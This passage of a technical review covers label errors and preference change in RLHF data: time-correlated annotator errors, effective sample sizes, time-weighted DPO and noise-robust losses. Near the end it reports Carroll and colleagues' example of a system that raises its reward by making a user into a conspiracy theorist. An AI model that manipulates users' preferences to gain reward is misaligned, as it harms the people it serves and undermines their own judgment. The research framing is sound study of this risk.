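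Zhu and Kang also trained their model on random integers between 1 and 1,000 as answers, and its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. None of these accounts explains this result well, because the model should rarely produce those integers, so most would seem to be inactive labels that only waste data. A possible explanation is that GRPO weights rare successes heavily. If one of 16 attempts matches a wrong label by chance, its normalised reward is 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. A few such matches could then teach the model to guess.

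All these tests used artificial errors. Zhu and Kang tested human errors using 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries. One researcher corrected the queries and another checked the corrections, and they found errors in 372. They trained five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original queries than on the corrected ones. The algorithm that corrects for error rates did not reliably help here either, perhaps because it assumes that errors are independent of the question, while people tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of question. Correcting the data worked because two people could agree on what a query should return, but most preference labels have no such agreed answer to check against.

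## Label errors that are correlated in time

In most of the tests described so far, researchers decided separately for each label whether to make it wrong. Human errors are more clustered in time. An annotator who is tired is probably still tired five minutes later, and a team that misreads a new instruction will misread it on every pair until someone notices. Such errors average out over a long enough period, but a dataset may not cover one, and while the errors last they can look like a change in what people want.

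### Causes that last seconds, hours or months

The shortest-lived cause is the influence of the previous item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets and found that giving one label could make the same label either more or less likely for the next item. An annotator who rated how subjective texts were for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) described in an interview how this might happen. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more objective.

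Randomizing which side each answer appears on protects preference labels from one kind of time-correlated error. Suppose a bored annotator keeps clicking the left-hand answer. If the concise answer is placed on the left at random half the time, each click chooses at random between concise and detailed, so the errors about concise answers are independent even though the clicks are strongly correlated. Random placement doesn't help when the annotator has grown tired of long answers, because that bias applies whichever side the long answer is on.

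*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that people label faster and faster over about their first 25 tweets. This finding concerns speed rather than accuracy, but people who are still learning a task may share mistakes that they later stop making.

Fatigue sets in later. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators over successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh. Two of the three accounted for most of the increase, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became common. The annotators may have been repeating labels without thinking, but a changed mix of texts could also lengthen the runs. Three equally common labels in random order give an average run of 1.5. If one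 label's share rises to 60 percent and the others fall to 20 percent each, the average rises to 1.8.

Low effort may also have little to do with fatigue. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, logged the time and keystrokes of 73 people who wrote reading-comprehension questions. Signs of shortcuts correlated with the writers' scores on tests of reflective thinking, which suggests a stable habit, but the researchers found no simple predictor of when someone would take a shortcut. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked fatigue in side-by-side preference labelling, but had only five annotators for each of three labelling formats, too few to estimate how errors correlate across a large workforce.

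Some errors last for a day or longer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether rhetorical contrasts in research papers were annoying. One called 5.6 percent of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A change in the annotator's mood or standard could explain the jump, as could a difference between the items in the two batches. Hidden repeats didn't show which explanation was right, because this annotator changed only two of 80 repeated labels to "annoying" and none away from it.

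A change in the interface can shift labels for as long as the new interface stays in use. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of the same task, which was to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Annotators marked 51.6 percent of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and over 58 percent when each question had its own screen. People who judged all their tweets for offensive language first marked 59.0 percent as offensive, compared with 54.4 percent for people who judged them all for hate speech first. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain lower quality in the second round. They call such effects noise if each tweet has one true label, and "researcher-induced concept drift" if the answers under each layout are equally valid. In both cases, a developer who changed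 the layout could see the share of tweets marked offensive jump by seven points although nobody's opinion had changed.

Other causes affect many annotators at once. Companies often get their labels through a few vendors, so a large workforce may share the same instructions, software and schedule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift as a common source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

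### Experiments on the order of items

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, measured order effects on a task with a right answer. Online workers saw circles of different sizes one at a time and placed each in one of ten bands, from the smallest tenth of the set to the largest. They couldn't revise earlier answers.

In one experiment, 240 workers each scored five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got slightly higher ones. Workers seem to have avoided extreme scores at the start because they didn't know what was still to come.

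Another 50 workers scored ten circles. One group saw five small circles followed by five large ones, and gave the large ones an average score of 8.99 out of 10. The other group saw the five large circles twice, and gave them an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second. In the second half of the task, the same large circles therefore scored 2.2 points higher among people who had seen small circles first.

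Such shifts can reverse a ranking. In a third experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. Afterward, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that implied the opposite.

Wang and Pananjady explain this with a simple model. A person who has seen t items, and ranks the latest one r-th from the bottom, gives it a score of

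r / (t + 1) + error.

The first item gets 1/2 whatever its size. In the third experiment, the last circle is larger than the first but gets only 2/6, because it ranks second from the bottom of five. To correct the scores, an algorithm finds the rank that best explains each score at that point in the sequence, and inserts the item at that rank among the earlier ones. A score of 0.33 on the fifth item implies that it ranks second from the bottom, so the algorithm correctly puts the last circle above the first.

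This correction can make the ranking worse when people already have some idea of the scale. On the data from all 120 orders, the raw scores ranked the items well, and the algorithm's ranking was worse. Wang and Pananjady therefore added a setting for prior knowledge, which treats the person as having seen n₀ items before the task. A larger n₀ means less correction. With n₀ at 5 or 10, the algorithm beat the raw scores in the second experiment. They suggest estimating n₀ from tasks where the true order is known, which is difficult for preferences.

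The size of these effects probably does not carry over to preference labels. The workers were developing a scale as they went, but someone comparing two answers sees both at once, so a general shift towards strictness should affect both alike. Growing impatience with length would not cancel out, because it would count more against the longer answer. Ratings of single items, such as the harm scores discussed earlier, are more like the circle task.

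Experiments on order effects in preference labels for language models are hard to find. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, found that judgments change with the order annotators see items, but did not study choices between AI answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists ordering and anchoring to earlier items as challenges, drawing on research into recommender systems. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used preference labels, but it measured how often choices changed, not whether changes within a session went in the same direction.

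### How much information correlated labels carry

Suppose that each label's deviation from the long-run average has variance σ², that neighbouring deviations have correlation φ, and that the correlation between deviations k labels apart is φᵏ. For a long series of N labels, the variance of the average is

(σ²/N) · (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + 2φ³ + …) = (σ²/N) · (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

Independent labels would give σ²/N, so the effective sample size is

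N(1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

| Correlation between neighbours | Independent labels that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1,857 |
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 818 |
| 0.5 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 53 |

A correlation of 0.9 is extreme for individual choices. If two options are equally common, runs of identical choices would average 20 in length, compared with 2 for independent choices. Weak correlations are more realistic, but they can do just as much harm if they last.

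Suppose an annotator's mood shifts the probability that they choose the concise answer up or down by 0.1 around an average of 0.8. Mood then explains only about 6 percent of the variance in the labels, since most of the variance comes from chance variation in each choice. Even if mood changes very slowly, with a correlation of 0.99 from one label to the next, neighbouring labels have a correlation of only 0.06. An analyst who put 0.06 into the formula would conclude that 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. The correct figure is about 80, because the correlation lasts for hundreds of labels rather than a few. A check for correlated errors therefore has to compare labels that are far apart as well as neighbours.

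The Kish design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which the first example applied to months, also applies to errors that annotators share within a team or vendor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 48 independent labels. At a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is about 25. Both correlations are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the real value for preference annotators.

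Hiring more people from the same vendors barely helps. With five clusters and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 5/0.1 = 50, however many annotators each cluster contains. Spreading the same 1,000 people over 50 clusters of 20 would raise it to about 345. Similarly, if the errors come from monthly conditions, a developer learns more from labels collected over ten more months than from ten times as many labels collected in one month.

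### Wider uncertainty and a shifted average

Shared working conditions can correlate annotators' errors and also shift their average. The shift doesn't depend on the correlation, though this is easy to forget because the same conditions can cause both.

Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare two equally good answers once, and their working conditions raise one answer's expected share from 0.50 to 0.53. If they err independently, the standard error is 0.016 and the shift is about 1.9 standard errors. With the clusters of 200 above, the standard error is 0.072 and the shift is only 0.4 standard errors, which makes the bias harder for an auditor to detect. The correlation doesn't create the bias, since the expected share is 0.53 in both cases, and a reward model would learn the same preference on average.

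Correlated errors can make the average label more precise but less accurate. Suppose people prefer the concise answer with probability 0.8, but in a tenth of cases an annotator picks the style they did not pick last time. Neighbouring labels then have a correlation of −0.1, so 1,000 of them estimate the average as precisely as about 1,200 independent ones. But the habit also lowers the share of concise choices from 0.8 to 0.745.

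The length of the data collection period also matters. If a labeler's impatience comes and goes over several months, its effect averages out in three years of labels, but in a dataset collected over six weeks it is no different from a systematic error. The reward model learns that error, and policy training can then amplify it.

The order in which annotators get their work determines what kind of mistake the reward model learns. Suppose they label coding questions in a month when they choose the concise answer 90% of the time, and medical questions in a month when they choose it 70% of the time, although the target is 80% for both. The concise answer's fitted lead is 2.20 for coding and 0.85 for medicine, so the reward model learns a difference between topics that only reflects when they were labelled. If the developer mixes the topics in both months, the shift in annotators' preferences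 affects each topic equally. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* relies on the same reasoning. Its items appeared in random order, so drift in the annotators' standards affects the overall rates more than the comparisons between kinds of item.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed the most detailed account of how annotators' preference labels can shift together. They suppose that each judgment depends on the annotator's state s, which includes mood, attention and self-control. If p_s is the probability of choosing a response in state s, the labels reflect the average of p_s over the states annotators were in while they worked. If strained states are common for a long period and push judgments the same way, the reward model learns the preferences people express under strain.

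They hypothesise that strained annotators come to favour immediate, unreserved validation, and that this validation also delays practical advice. The strain might carry over from other jobs, such as labelling violent material, or come from preference labelling itself when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

Each route would leave a different pattern in the labels. If workers carry strain over from earlier tasks, their choices should depend on what those tasks were. If the prompts themselves are the cause, choices should shift during a session as distressing prompts become more frequent. An auditor who has annotator identifiers could look for drift within each person's sessions and for many people changing at the same time. An auditor who has only timestamps could still look for sudden breaks in the labels and for drift that occurs only on sensitive topics.

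The hypothesis loses support if the labels stay stable over time once the analysis controls for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. It also loses support if individual labelers don't drift within sessions, or if simple operational facts explain the drift.

Some of the predicted patterns are ambiguous. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect annotators to change together around events such as new instructions, but annotators who were just following the new instructions would also change together. A sudden rise in distressing prompts at one vendor, with the same instructions at every vendor, would be a better test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict that the preference for validating responses grows steadily with exposure to distressing content. This could be a result of strain, but annotators might instead be learning what helps people in distress, in which case the labels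 would be improving. Time off could help separate these explanations, since strain should ease with rest and knowledge should mostly remain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence from preference annotation, so they rely on reports from content moderation and safety labelling, which describe repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little mental health support. Companies own the data that would test the main prediction. Their planned pilot study would compare outputs from three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, on 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether annotators' strain caused any difference.

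If the hypothesis is right, testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem, because those labels would share the bias.

### A flip rate that changes with time

Time can also affect how often annotators err without giving the errors a direction. In the temporal label noise model, the flip rate is a function of time, e(t), so the earlier formula for the observed share of a pair with target probability p becomes

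q(t) = e(t) + (1 − 2e(t))p.

Suppose the target share of labels favouring one response in a pair stays at 0.8 all year, but annotators reverse 5 percent of labels in the first half and 35 percent in the second. The observed share falls from 0.77 to 0.59. A developer who corrects each half for a constant error rate of 20 percent gets 0.95 and then 0.65, which looks like a large change in preference. The same correction gives 0.8 for the whole year because annotators labelled the pair equally often in both halves, so the two errors cancel.

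Ignoring the dates also wastes information. For an evenly matched pair, a label from the first half carries 81 percent as much information as an error-free one, and a label from the second half carries 9 percent. Weighting the labels to reflect this difference yields 25 percent more information than weighting them equally.

Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, introduced the model for sensor recordings in which every moment has a label, such as the activity of a person wearing a motion sensor. In their version, a matrix Q(t) gives the probability of recording each label at time t, given the true label. During training, the method applies Q(t) to the classifier's predictions before comparing them with the recorded labels, so the classifier doesn't have to imitate the errors. They prove that with the right Q(t), this leads on average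 to the same classifier as training on clean labels. Since Q(t) is usually unknown, their main method, TENOR, estimates it with a small neural network while training the classifier.

The experiments used four real datasets and one synthetic one, whose labels were treated as correct before errors were added. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels for one dataset of human movements, with an average flip rate of 30 percent. VolMinNet is an existing method that estimates a constant flip rate.

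| Flip rate over time | No correction | VolMinNet | TENOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75.5% | 88.3% | 97.9% |
| Exponential | 70.0% | 81.3% | 96.6% |
| Linear | 72.9% | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| S-shaped | 74.0% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
| Wave-like | 76.0% | 86.5% | 98.3% |
| Rising for one class, falling for the other | 70.6% | 85.1% | 95.8% |

TENOR leads in every row, by 9.6 points when the label error rate is constant and by 10.7 to 16.6 points when it changes. A constant rate leaves nothing about time to model, so modelling time probably accounts for the smaller part of TENOR's advantage. A version of VolMinNet that estimates a separate rate for each moment scored 82.4 percent in the last row, worse than the original. On recordings of brain activity during sleep, TENOR and VolMinNet were practically tied at 70.4 and 70.3 percent.

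Nagaraj and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, training with the same loss twice, once using the true curve of flip rates and once using its average. The average consistently gave worse results. Assuming a constant rate therefore reduces accuracy, but by less than TENOR's lead suggests.

The method would need changes before it could work on preference labels. It learns e(t) from many recordings that share the same clock. In labelling sessions, a label's position in the session could serve as that clock, so a developer could estimate how errors increase with fatigue. Calendar dates don't repeat, so they don't provide the many recordings the method needs. The method also assumes, in effect, that some examples are clear-cut, so any remaining doubt about their labels must come from errors. A preference that people hold with probability 0.8 would therefore look like a certain preference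 with 20 percent errors. The model allows the error rate to vary over time, but it doesn't describe a mood that shifts a whole month's labels towards one kind of answer.

### A bad month that looks like a change in values

Suppose annotators again label the concise-or-detailed choice 1,000 times a month, and the target stays at 0.8 all year. In August, their vendor also has them check medical reports for omissions every morning. They carry the habit into their afternoon comparisons and start to favour detailed answers. The medical project ends on 31 August.

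From January to July, the concise answer wins between 788 and 812 comparisons a month, no more variation than chance would produce. In August it wins 440. The table shows the concise answer's fitted lead from July on, using three sets of labels. The correct lead is 1.39 throughout.

| Month | Wins for the concise answer | Lead from that month alone | Lead from the last three months | Lead from all labels since January |
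|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 801 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| August | 440 | −0.24 | 0.74 | 1.12 |
| September | 795 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| October | 809 | 1.44 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| November | 798 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.19 |

At the end of August, the developer can't tell from these counts that the change is temporary. In the earlier example of value change, the concise share also fell from 0.8 to 0.44, and it stayed there. If the labels were independent, a fall of this size would be about 28 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But because this calculation assumes independence, it can't rule out a cause that all the annotators share for a month.

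When shared errors are rare, past data can also make labels seem far more reliable than they are. The first seven months show no sign of correlation within months, so a developer would estimate a design effect of about 1 and treat the 7,000 labels as equivalent to 7,000 independent ones. With the full year's data, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.06, making all 12,000 labels equivalent to about 200 independent ones. One unusual month accounts for almost the entire difference.

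A developer who retrains on August's labels alone gets a reward model that favours the detailed answer. If λ = 0.1 and the starting policy gives each answer half the time, the new policy gives the detailed answer about 92 percent of the time. Averaging over three months keeps the concise answer ahead, but its lead stays at about half the correct size until August drops out of the average in November. Using all the labels since January reduces August's effect the most, but would also be the slowest to follow a real change.

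In September the share returns to normal, which rules out a lasting change but doesn't prove that August's labels were wrong. If people had been using the assistant to prepare for an annual audit, they might really have wanted detailed reasons for a month, and the counts would have been the same.

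## What happens when the values being learned change

If people had continued to prefer detailed answers after August, a developer who waited for the labels to return to normal would have kept catering to a preference that users no longer held. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of repeated choices about who should receive a donated kidney, points out that two standard training methods, RLHF and DPO, assume stable preferences.

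### Preferences that depend on time

The time-dependent Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r(x, y, t) at each time t, and value change is a lasting change in the difference between two responses' scores. If the probability of choosing the more concise of two answers falls permanently from 0.8 to 0.2, its score goes from 1.39 above the other's to 1.39 below. The labels depend only on this difference, so if rising standards lower every score equally, people could become dissatisfied with every answer without the labels showing it.

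The overall share of concise choices can also fall while every gap stays the same, for example because users start asking more medical questions, where they have always wanted detail. Researchers sometimes call this "virtual drift" and reserve "real drift" for a change in the right label for the same input. Although Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, sees little practical need for the distinction, it matters for preference labels because a reward model that scores each request separately needs no correction when only the mix of requests has changed.

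Žliobaitė describes several patterns of change, using the example of a newspaper reader called Kate. In a sudden change, Kate becomes interested in New Zealand meat prices on the day she has to write an article about them. In a gradual change, her interest in property news grows as she thinks about buying a flat, and for a while she reads both her old topics and the new one. An incremental change passes through many small steps and is visible only over a longer period. In a recurring change, an old interest returns at no fixed time, as when Kate looks up racing drivers after a race.

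When a preference changes gradually, the first labels that follow the new preference are easy to confuse with noise, as Žliobaitė notes. Suppose people judge by the new standard in a tenth of their choices, and under that standard they pick the concise answer with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8. Its overall share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A flip rate of 10 percent under the old standard alone produces the same share.

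*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures the speed of a change by the number of samples that arrive before the new pattern is established. A three-month shift is therefore gradual in one year of labels but looks sudden in ten years of labels. Recurring changes are also hard to reconcile with the idea that value change is lasting. If users want full reasons before every annual audit, a developer who discards old labels after each change has to relearn that preference every year.

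Few studies have directly measured how often preferences change. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants over months of conversation, 160 people rated six preferences related to a planned event in their lives, once before it and again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the events, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That is a large change, though some of it may be ordinary inconsistency, since people also change their ratings when nothing has happened.

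The test uses generated conversations in which life events change a user's preferences, and it includes the old values among the possible answers. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 percent. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that they often picked the outdated value. Models released since then may do better.

Some human judgments hardly change over years. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared models that predict human judgments with versions trained only on early years. The early version was out of date on two of five tasks, predicting press pickup and upvotes for jokes, but not on peer review, spotlight selection or news curation. The dates are those of the items, not the judgments, and all five tasks concern decisions by editors, reviewers or crowds, so the result may not carry over to preference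 labels, but it is evidence against assuming that every preference drifts.

### How pooling hides a reversal

Suppose annotators choose the concise answer with probability 0.8 for the first 67 percent of the labels. Their preference then reverses, and they choose it with probability 0.2 for the last 33 percent. Its share of all the labels is

0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.602.

Now suppose the preference never changes, but annotators reverse a random 33 percent of their labels. A correct label favours the concise answer with probability 0.8 and a reversed one with probability 0.2, so the share is

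0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.602.

The two calculations are identical, but 0.33 is the share of labels collected after the change in the first and the flip rate in the second. A developer who has only the pooled counts can't tell whether the values changed or the labels were noisy, however many labels there are.

A partial change in preference can also look like label noise. If a preference falls from p, above one half, to p′ for a fraction f of the labels, the pooled share is the same as under a flip rate of f(p − p′)/(2p − 1). If the change affects only some kinds of pair, it looks like a flip rate that varies between pairs. A method that estimates such rates without using the labels' dates, like the one in *When Human Preferences Flip*, could treat the new preference as error.

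A reward model trained on the pooled labels keeps a weakened form of the old preference. It gives the concise answer a lead of 0.41, although that answer's lead under current preferences is −1.39. Policy training then reverses most of the weakening. With λ = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy gives the concise answer about 98 percent of the time, even though people now choose the detailed answer four times out of five.

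Correcting for noise makes the result worse because it restores the outdated preference at full strength. Robust DPO with a flip rate of 33 percent turns the observed share of 0.602 into (0.602 − 0.33)/0.34 = 0.8. Waiting for new labels to outweigh the old ones is also slow. If labels arrive at a steady rate and the old preference lasted eight months, the pooled labels favour the concise answer until the new preference has also lasted eight months.

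The opposite mistake is to treat noise as change. Suppose the preference is stable and a third of the labels are random errors, but the developer believes that people have recently changed their minds and keeps only the latest third of the data. The share is still about 0.602, but its standard error is 1.7 times as large. If the errors are correlated in time, the damage is greater, because the latest labels may come from a month like August, and the system then learns that month's errors as if they were people's preferences.

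According to *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), errors arise in an assistant's record of a user's preferences because the true preferences are hidden and because they can change at any time. The remedies for these two causes conflict, as in the earlier choice between retraining every month and averaging over a longer period.

Whether it is worse to mistake noise for change or change for noise depends on the subject. If a system is three months late in following a change in stylistic taste, users are mildly annoyed. A month of careless labels on dangerous requests could teach a system to comply with them, so a developer has reason to update it more slowly on those requests. Slow updating also has a drawback when norms change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which studies whole populations, argues that a system that strongly aligns people to their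 past preferences becomes steadily less suited to their circumstances.

### Giving older labels less weight

Son and colleagues designed non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) for labels that come with dates. The developer divides the collection period into time steps and calls the present step T. The aim is to learn the reward at T. Each label from an earlier step t contributes the ordinary DPO loss multiplied by a weight:

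γ^(T − t − 1) · (−log σ(h)),

where h is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one in DPO's implicit reward. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter. At γ = 0.9, labels from the latest step have a weight of 1, labels from the step before have 0.9, and labels ten steps older than the latest have 0.35. As γ approaches 1, the method turns into ordinary DPO.

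The weight only makes an old label's push on the policy weaker. NS-DPO doesn't estimate when the preference changed or what it was before.

Son and colleagues analyse the method for policies whose scores are a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. They assume that the total change in the weights over the whole period, whether gradual or sudden, stays below a known limit called the variation budget. They also assume that the starting policy's responses vary in every feature that could matter, and that every time step has some minimum number of labels.

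Under these assumptions, they bound the regret, which is how much less expected reward the trained policy earns than the best policy for current preferences. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels. Comparable bounds for stable rewards shrink with the square root, so halving them takes only four times as many. The bound also grows with the square root of the variation budget. The underlying error combines a learning error, which comes from having limited labels, and a tracking error, which arises because old labels reflect old preferences. Lowering γ reduces the tracking error but increases the learning error.

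The analysis also gives a value for the discount, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the variation budget and d the number of features. A developer can't normally use this formula, because it requires knowing how much preferences have changed.

The first experiment was a small simulation with eight features, sixteen possible responses, and 100 time steps with 20 labels each. The true preference was constant for the first 33 steps, shifted gradually over the next 33, and then stayed constant. The formula gives γ ≈ 0.94 here, but the exact value mattered little, since NS-DPO picked the better response in more than 80 percent of test pairs for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Ordinary DPO did worst of the methods compared. A sliding window, which uses only the latest labels and weights them equally, could match NS-DPO but needed more training steps. It worked best with a window of 33 steps, about the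 length of the final stable period.

Son and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an open language model from Meta, on three datasets with artificial drift.

| Source of the labels | How they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on global issues | gradually, from answers given in the US to those given in Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, ordinary DPO about 55% |
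| UltraFeedback responses | suddenly, from one reward model's choices to another's | NS-DPO above 50% throughout, ordinary DPO far lower when the change was late and large |
| Prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF | suddenly or gradually, from a helpfulness score to a safety score | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead under gradual change |

In the experiments with a sudden change, the largest differences were about 20 points, and they occurred when the new labels contradicted the old ones on most pairs and the change happened shortly before the end. If the labels change at step 81 of 100, only 20 percent of them reflect the current preference, but γ = 0.95 gives that 20 percent about 65 percent of the total weight, so they outweigh the older labels. For the survey data, the researchers also tried adding the date to the prompt so that the model could learn how preferences depend on time.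 This gave no meaningful improvement over ordinary DPO.

On the third dataset, NS-DPO had an advantage that a developer wouldn't have, because Son and colleagues set γ from the true date of the change, using γ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − change point). For a change at step 81, this gives a γ of about 0.76, so labels from before the change have less than 1 percent of the weight of the latest ones. The other two datasets used a fixed γ of 0.95 and are better evidence. However, the researchers simulated change in these experiments by replacing one country's answers or one reward model's choices with another's, so they didn't test the method on people who had changed their minds.

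### The price of discounting

Discounting discards information whether or not anything has changed. The effective sample size of weighted labels is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If every time step has the same number of labels and the series is long, they carry as much information as the unweighted labels from

(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

time steps. That is 19 steps at γ = 0.9 and under 6 at γ = 0.7, however far back the data go. The simulation's 2,000 labels were therefore worth about 380 at γ = 0.9 and only 60 at γ = 0.5. Sixty labels were enough for a problem with eight features, but a language model has far more to learn, and the price there is probably higher.

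The table shows results for several discounts when the preference reverses from 0.8 to 0.2, 33 steps before the end of a 100-step series. The last column gives the typical error in the estimate when the preference is instead stable but shared conditions randomly move each step's share up or down by 0.1.

| γ | Effective time steps | Learned share after the reversal (correct value 0.20) | Typical error from shared swings |
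|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.20 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.023 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 0.53 | 0.010 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 100 | 0.60 | 0.010 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the reward model still scores the concise answer higher after a third of the collection period. At γ = 0.7, it fully learns the reversed preference, but shared swings cause four times as much error as they do without discounting.

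The same trade-off appears when the share has been 0.8 for a long time and drops to 0.2 for one step. The latest step has a fraction 1 − γ of the total weight, so the estimate falls to 0.62 at γ = 0.7, to 0.74 at 0.9 and to 0.77 at 0.95. If the share instead stays at 0.2, the estimate crosses 0.5 after about 2, 7 and 14 steps respectively.

Discounting can also weaken preferences that have not changed but that nobody has labelled again. Suppose a developer collected labels on medical emergencies once, a year ago, and has collected labels on everyday requests every week since. With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, the emergency labels now have about 0.4 percent of the weight of the newest ones. A network that has to fit all the labels at once in limited training would learn very little from them.

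No single discount factor γ suits preferences that change at different speeds. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes choosing weights over time as deciding which values to keep and which to replace. A developer who applies the same γ to every label makes that decision for tone, politics and safety all at once.

A developer can also keep every label until a statistical detector signals a change, rather than discounting labels continuously. Žliobaitė calls such methods trigger-based. They avoid the constant loss of information but depend entirely on the detector, and August's labels would have set off most detectors. Both approaches usually assume that the near future will resemble the recent past, though Žliobaitė says researchers rarely state this assumption. It fails when changes recur, because last year's audit season may then be a better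 guide than last month.

Other methods update the system continuously from its interactions with users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that such training quickly reversed a learned behaviour after the user's preference changed, and kept earlier preferences that were compatible with the new ones. *COPE* (2026) simulated a change by replacing one user with another while keeping the stored description of the first, and performance recovered as training went on. These tests show that a system can unlearn an old preference, but each introduced a change that the system was meant to follow. They therefore favour fast adaptation, which would be a weakness during a month of bad labels.

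### When resistance to noise becomes resistance to change

The loss functions that protect best against label errors may also delay learning a new value. Hölder-DPO, the noise-robust method from Fujisawa and colleagues, gives a label less influence the less likely it is under the model. The first labels that express a new preference are unlikely under a model trained on the old one, so they may get little influence too.

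Suppose the model has learned that people choose the concise answer with probability 0.8, and the reversal to 0.2 has just begun. In ordinary DPO, a label for the detailed answer has an influence of 0.8 and a label for the concise answer has 0.2, so surprising labels push the model four times as hard as expected ones, which is how it catches up. With its usual setting, Hölder-DPO multiplies these influences by the squares of the labels' probabilities, 0.04 and 0.64, which gives 0.032 and 0.128. A surprising label then pushes only a quarter as hard as an expected one, and even less if the old preference was firmer.

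Developers may delete the same labels before later training runs. Fujisawa and colleagues define contamination as flipped labels that make up less than half the data. In the reversal example, 33 percent of the labels express the new preference, so they could be mistaken for contamination. If developers used the model to list likely mislabels, the list would include many of these labels. Deleting them would remove evidence of the change and leave a dataset that mostly expresses the outdated preference.

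*ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) is meant to follow changing preferences, but it similarly limits how quickly it adapts. The system estimates a user's satisfaction with each answer from the user's next message and trains an adaptive scorer on these estimates. It regularly uses the scorer to score stored answers again, then averages the new and old scores. The new score gets almost full weight when the two are similar, but less weight than the old one when they contradict each other. This protects against an unstable scorer but also slows the response to a true reversal in preferences. The scorer still followed the changes in Zhang's test, which introduced a new kind of preference every 500 steps.

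The conflict extends beyond these two methods, because a robust loss treats a surprising label as evidence of error, while a method that follows change treats it as evidence that the model is out of date. Without dates, repeated judgments or other information about the cause, a surprising label supports both explanations equally.

### Changes that the AI causes

The causes of change discussed so far come from outside the system, but an assistant that talks to people every day can also influence what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decision-making to include this influence.

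In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action, and receives a reward that depends on the action and on the states before and after it. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. A person may therefore judge the same action differently after θ changes.

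Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. He rates being shown them at −100 in his original state and at +100 afterwards. These ratings cancel out over two steps, but over three or more, a system scored on the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by both his original and his new standards.

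They then compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts.

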